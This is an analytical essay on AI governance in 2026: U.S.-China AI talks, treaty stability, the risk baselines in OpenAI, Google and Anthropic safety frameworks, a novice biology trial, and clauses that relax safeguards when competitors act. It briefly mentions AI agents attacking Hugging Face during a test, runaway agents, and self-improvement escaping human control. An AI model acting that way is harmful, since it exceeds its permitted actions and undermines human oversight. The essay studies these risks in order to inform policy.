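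In November Amodei asked for legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, with whom Anthropic had already begun working. It would also regulate the pace of the most advanced AI, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without effective human control. Amodei still described a complete stop as both "infeasible and undesirable", so passing this legislation would not show that a stop was possible. Anthropic, which he runs, was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and rules on pace might protect its position near the front. That is a reason to examine the details of his proposal closely, but the incidents he cites happened regardless of his motives.

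### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Cowen wrote in 2023 that he did not think any international cooperation on AI was an option, but by late 2026 the U.S. and China were discussing it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. At a White House summit that week, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

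Bessent expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI and, by Bessent's account, agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that officials had yet to settle the details of the warning channel.

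These announcements don't limit the AI systems that either country may train. A warning channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it gives neither government a reason to slow down. Cowen was therefore wrong about cooperation in general but has so far been right about limits on AI, the kind of cooperation his argument depends on. Such limits may still come later, as they did with nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles nine years later.

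At the September summit, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes. They repeated the exchange in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination on safety and Trump opposed any global regulation that might constrain AI. These positions don't fit the usual rivalry argument, in which a cautious America would lose to a China that refuses to slow down.

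Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept limits, because a country that is behind loses little by asking the leader to be careful. Chinese reactions to Amodei's appeal were also hostile. According to Alberto, the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The reaction is understandable because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while America restricts its supply of chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department added new restrictions on renting advanced chips remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chip controls may make room for a slowdown by lengthening the American lead, but they also make an agreement harder to reach.

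### Would a binding agreement hold?

Nobody has tried a binding limit on AI development between the two countries, so we can't tell from the events of 2026 whether one would work. Aschenbrenner makes the best argument that it would fail. He thinks an arms agreement is stable only if neither side can gain much by cheating. In the 1980s America and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. When both sides have 5,000 warheads, one side secretly building 200 more hardly changes the balance, but if both had none, a side that secretly built 200 could dictate terms to the other.

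He expects an AI agreement to resemble the case with no warheads, because better chips and algorithms make powerful models easier to build every year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If that continued during a two-year halt by the leading developers, an outsider could then match their last models with a ninth of the computing power.

This is a serious objection to a complete halt, but two things weaken it. The leading developers produce much of the progress in algorithms, so a halt that covered their research would slow the improvement that outsiders rely on. A treaty could also let everyone keep improving at an agreed pace instead of stopping. A cheat would then have to overtake developers who were still making progress, which would give inspectors more time to notice a large data centre doing forbidden work. The treaty's drafters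 would have to resolve the technical question of whether inspectors could tell forbidden training from permitted use of the same chips.

Politics is the more immediate obstacle. The incidents of 2026 were alarming enough to produce pauses of a few weeks, a voluntary accord and a warning channel, but not a law or treaty that slows anyone down. A worse incident might change that, and so might another president, but Trump has about two years left in office. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in that time.

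## What baseline do AI developers use when they test for catastrophic risk?

A company that keeps developing AI has to decide whether each new model is too dangerous to release. It usually tries to estimate how much the model would add to what people can already do. This is the model's *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = risk if the company releases the model − risk if it does not

The *total risk* is the risk if the company releases the model. It can be high even when it is only slightly higher than the risk without the release, just as one more car adds almost nothing to a city's smog even if the smog is deadly. The risk without the release depends on which testing baseline the company chooses. A model may seem dangerous compared with the search engines of 2021 but harmless compared with the chatbots already on sale.

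These tests concern harms far smaller than extinction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The tests are still relevant to existential risk, because anyone using AI to engineer a pandemic that threatened humanity would probably need at least the abilities these tests measure.

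### What companies compare their models with

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI is therefore comparing its models with a world before ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, and makes no allowance for what earlier models could already do.

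OpenAI uses different baselines for other dangers. For AI that speeds up AI research, the High threshold is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. For hacking, the High threshold is a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but OpenAI doesn't give a date for "existing". The baseline could therefore drift, because a bottleneck that criminals get past with this year's model would no longer be there for next year's model to remove.

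The higher "Critical" thresholds for biology and hacking hardly depend on a baseline, because they mostly describe what a model can do outright, such as producing a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, keeps the 2021 baseline. But its lowest tier covers models with little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". The framework gives no year for that comparison, and search engines now answer many questions with AI. The 2021 baseline may also change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

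Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, uses baselines without fixed dates. A footnote defines the extra harm from misuse as "relative to a baseline without generative AI". This is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline but should stay useful for longer, because it can include better laboratory equipment and ordinary software while still excluding generative AI. For AI research, Google asks whether progress has accelerated substantially from "historical rates", without specifying the years. If those rates come to include the fast progress of 2025 and 2026, the next acceleration will look smaller.

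Anthropic has changed its approach more than the other two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3, under which it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses both overall and marginal risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

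### How small steps add up

Suppose that someone attempting a biological attack without AI has a 2% chance of success, and that each of five model generations raises the chance by a fifth over the last. (The 2% is invented, and so is the steady rise.)

| Model generation | Chance of success | Increase over the previous generation | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 20% | 44% |
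| 3 | 3.5% | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 20% | 149% |

If each of five models raises the chance of success by 20% over the previous one, the fifth makes it about 2.5 times as high as with no AI (1.2⁵ = 2.49). Suppose a company refuses to release any model that raises the chance by more than half. It would release all five if it compared each with the previous generation, but it would reject the third if it compared that model with no AI.

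The increase from each release looks even smaller when expressed as a number of attacks. If a hundred groups tried each year, two would succeed without AI and about five with the fifth generation, but each release would add less than one successful attack a year.

None of the three companies uses its previous model as the official baseline for biological weapons risk, but the same problem can arise when a company decides which new versions need full testing. Google handles this fairly well by comparing each new version with the last one that was fully assessed, so a series of small updates should eventually trigger another full assessment. If Google compared each version only with the one just before it, those updates might never trigger one.

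A fixed baseline counts the risk added by other new technology as well as by AI. Suppose that better laboratory kits alone had raised an attacker's chance of success from 2% in 2021 to 3% in 2026, and that a new AI model raised it to 4%. The chance would have doubled since 2021, which is the better measure of how dangerous the world has become. To judge AI's contribution, it is better to compare the 4% with the 3% that the tools of 2026 allow without AI, an increase of a third. A company deciding on safeguards needs both measures. It also can't easily recreate the conditions of 2021, because the internet of 2026 is full of text that AI wrote.

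### A trial with a measured baseline

Companies often rely on written tests, which don't measure a human baseline in the laboratory. Models already outperform experts on questions about designing and troubleshooting biology experiments. But written tests can't show whether a beginner knows what to ask a model or has the manual skill to follow its answer.

Hong and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do real laboratory work with either access to AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The tasks came from synthetic biology and were dual-use, meaning the same skills can serve medicine or weapons. The researchers registered the study in advance, fixed their statistical analysis before they learned who was in which group, and had independent assessors judge the results. They describe it as the largest public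 randomised trial of its kind.

In the AI group, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Those percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person.

This is good evidence that the AI models of the time did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate from about 9 percentage points worse to about 6 points better, which includes a near doubling. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of producing a statistically significant result.

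OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had. By that standard, four successes against five would not clear a model.

The choice of baseline also determines how large a trial has to be. Starting from the internet group's 6.6%, these are rough numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

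| True effect of AI on the success rate | Novices needed |
|---|---|
| Up by a fifth (one model generation in the example above) | about 12,000 |
| Doubled | about 630 |
| Up 2.5 times (five generations) | about 320 |

Comparing one model with the next would require 12,000 beginners to do laboratory work, and nobody is likely to run a trial that large. Comparing the fifth generation with no AI would require only about twice as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited. So even a company that cared only about the change from its previous model to its latest one might do better to compare each model with a fixed baseline.

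How well the trial's results apply to later models depends on why so few people succeeded. If beginners mostly lacked manual skill and practice, a more capable chatbot may not help them much. If they asked the wrong questions or failed to notice their own mistakes, a model that takes the lead and checks each step could help a great deal. The overall success rates don't show which explanation is right. The tested models were also more than half a year old when the results came out in February 2026, and METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months.

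The trial also concerned novices, so it bears on OpenAI's High threshold but not on the Critical one, which a model can reach by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Its most lasting contribution may be the 6.6% figure, because researchers who repeat the same work with newer models can compare their results with it instead of with the previous year's chatbot.

### When a rival has already released a similar model

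Even a company with a fixed baseline may relax its safeguards because of what another company has done. The Preparedness Framework allows this if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release rigorously. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
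- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It also reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The clause is narrower than this report suggests, because it concerns the level of safeguards and comes with conditions. But the release of a Critical model depends on its safeguards, so lowering them could have much the same effect.

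Another passage in the framework is less noticed but may matter more. It has OpenAI's internal safety group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models as one factor when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This passage does not require a public acknowledgement or a lead over the rival, so another company's careless release could influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

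Google also considers other companies' models when it judges the risk of misuse. It reasons that if similarly capable models are publicly available with few protections, releasing another one probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker protection against model theft if that protection is at least as strong as what others apply to similar models. These passages don't require Google to announce that it has relied on a rival's behaviour, or to stay ahead of that rival.

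Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under version 3 the company no longer pledges to pause when it lacks adequate safeguards if it does not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The comparison can also favour caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Rivals may want to cite Astra when they release similar models. But according to OpenAI's launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. If the refusals hold up, a rival with weaker safeguards could not fairly claim that its model added no risk.

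### Does one company's restraint matter?

The defence of these clauses resembles Cowen's argument about China. Suppose an attacker can already download a model that will help with a bioweapon. A second company that spends heavily to make its equally capable model refuse will inconvenience legitimate biologists and protect almost nobody, because the attacker will use the first model. Google makes a version of this argument when it says that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

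This is a good argument when the models are interchangeable and the first company can't withdraw its own. It is weaker when the rival's model is expensive, hard to use or likely to disappear. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 misuse attempts and a rival's stopped 80, OpenAI could lower its figure to 81 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. Successful misuse of its own model would rise from 1 attempt in 100 to 19. Whether this increased the overall risk would depend on how many of the people behind those attempts could have used the rival's model instead, which OpenAI would have to estimate.

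Marginal risk also fails as a way to assign responsibility. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, and attackers need only one of them. Together, the releases create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If either company withdrew its model, the chance would still be 1%, so each company's marginal risk is zero. But if both withdrew, the danger would disappear.

The problem grows with the number of companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies. If the first unprotected release created a 1% yearly risk and each of the other eleven developers added 0.1 percentage points, the total would reach 2.1%, though each of those eleven could say it had hardly increased the risk.

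If two companies both followed OpenAI's condition about staying more protective, neither could drop below the other, which would prevent one kind of downward spiral. But a third company with no such rule could set a very low standard, and the other two could then move down towards it. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that other companies share several of the faults he finds in OpenAI's policy, but adds, "Reality does not grade on a curve." He was explaining his criticism of OpenAI, but the remark applies equally to safeguards that a company judges by its rivals' standards.

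It is also unclear who would catch a company that judged its rivals too harshly or itself too kindly. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's April version, calls that version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. A company will find it especially hard to compare itself fairly with a competitor, because it knows its own safeguards far better and benefits from finding the competitor's worse.

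The defence is weakest for systems that cause harm on their own. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, no criminal was choosing between their help and a rival's, so the attack would have added just as much harm if a similar model had existed elsewhere. Google's policy partly reflects this. It lists rival models among the factors for judging whether safeguards against misuse are adequate, but omits them from the corresponding list for AI research and misalignment, which covers systems that might undermine human control. It still allows comparisons with rivals when Google sets protection against theft.

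Anthropic's decision to report overall risk as well as marginal risk is the most direct response to the problem of responsibility. GovAI describes the reports as a way for the company to signal that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous. A reader could see a small marginal risk next to a large total. But a company can publish that warning and release the model anyway. To limit the total, somebody with authority over all the developers would have to cap it, as governments cap a city's air pollution, and divide the allowed risk among them.
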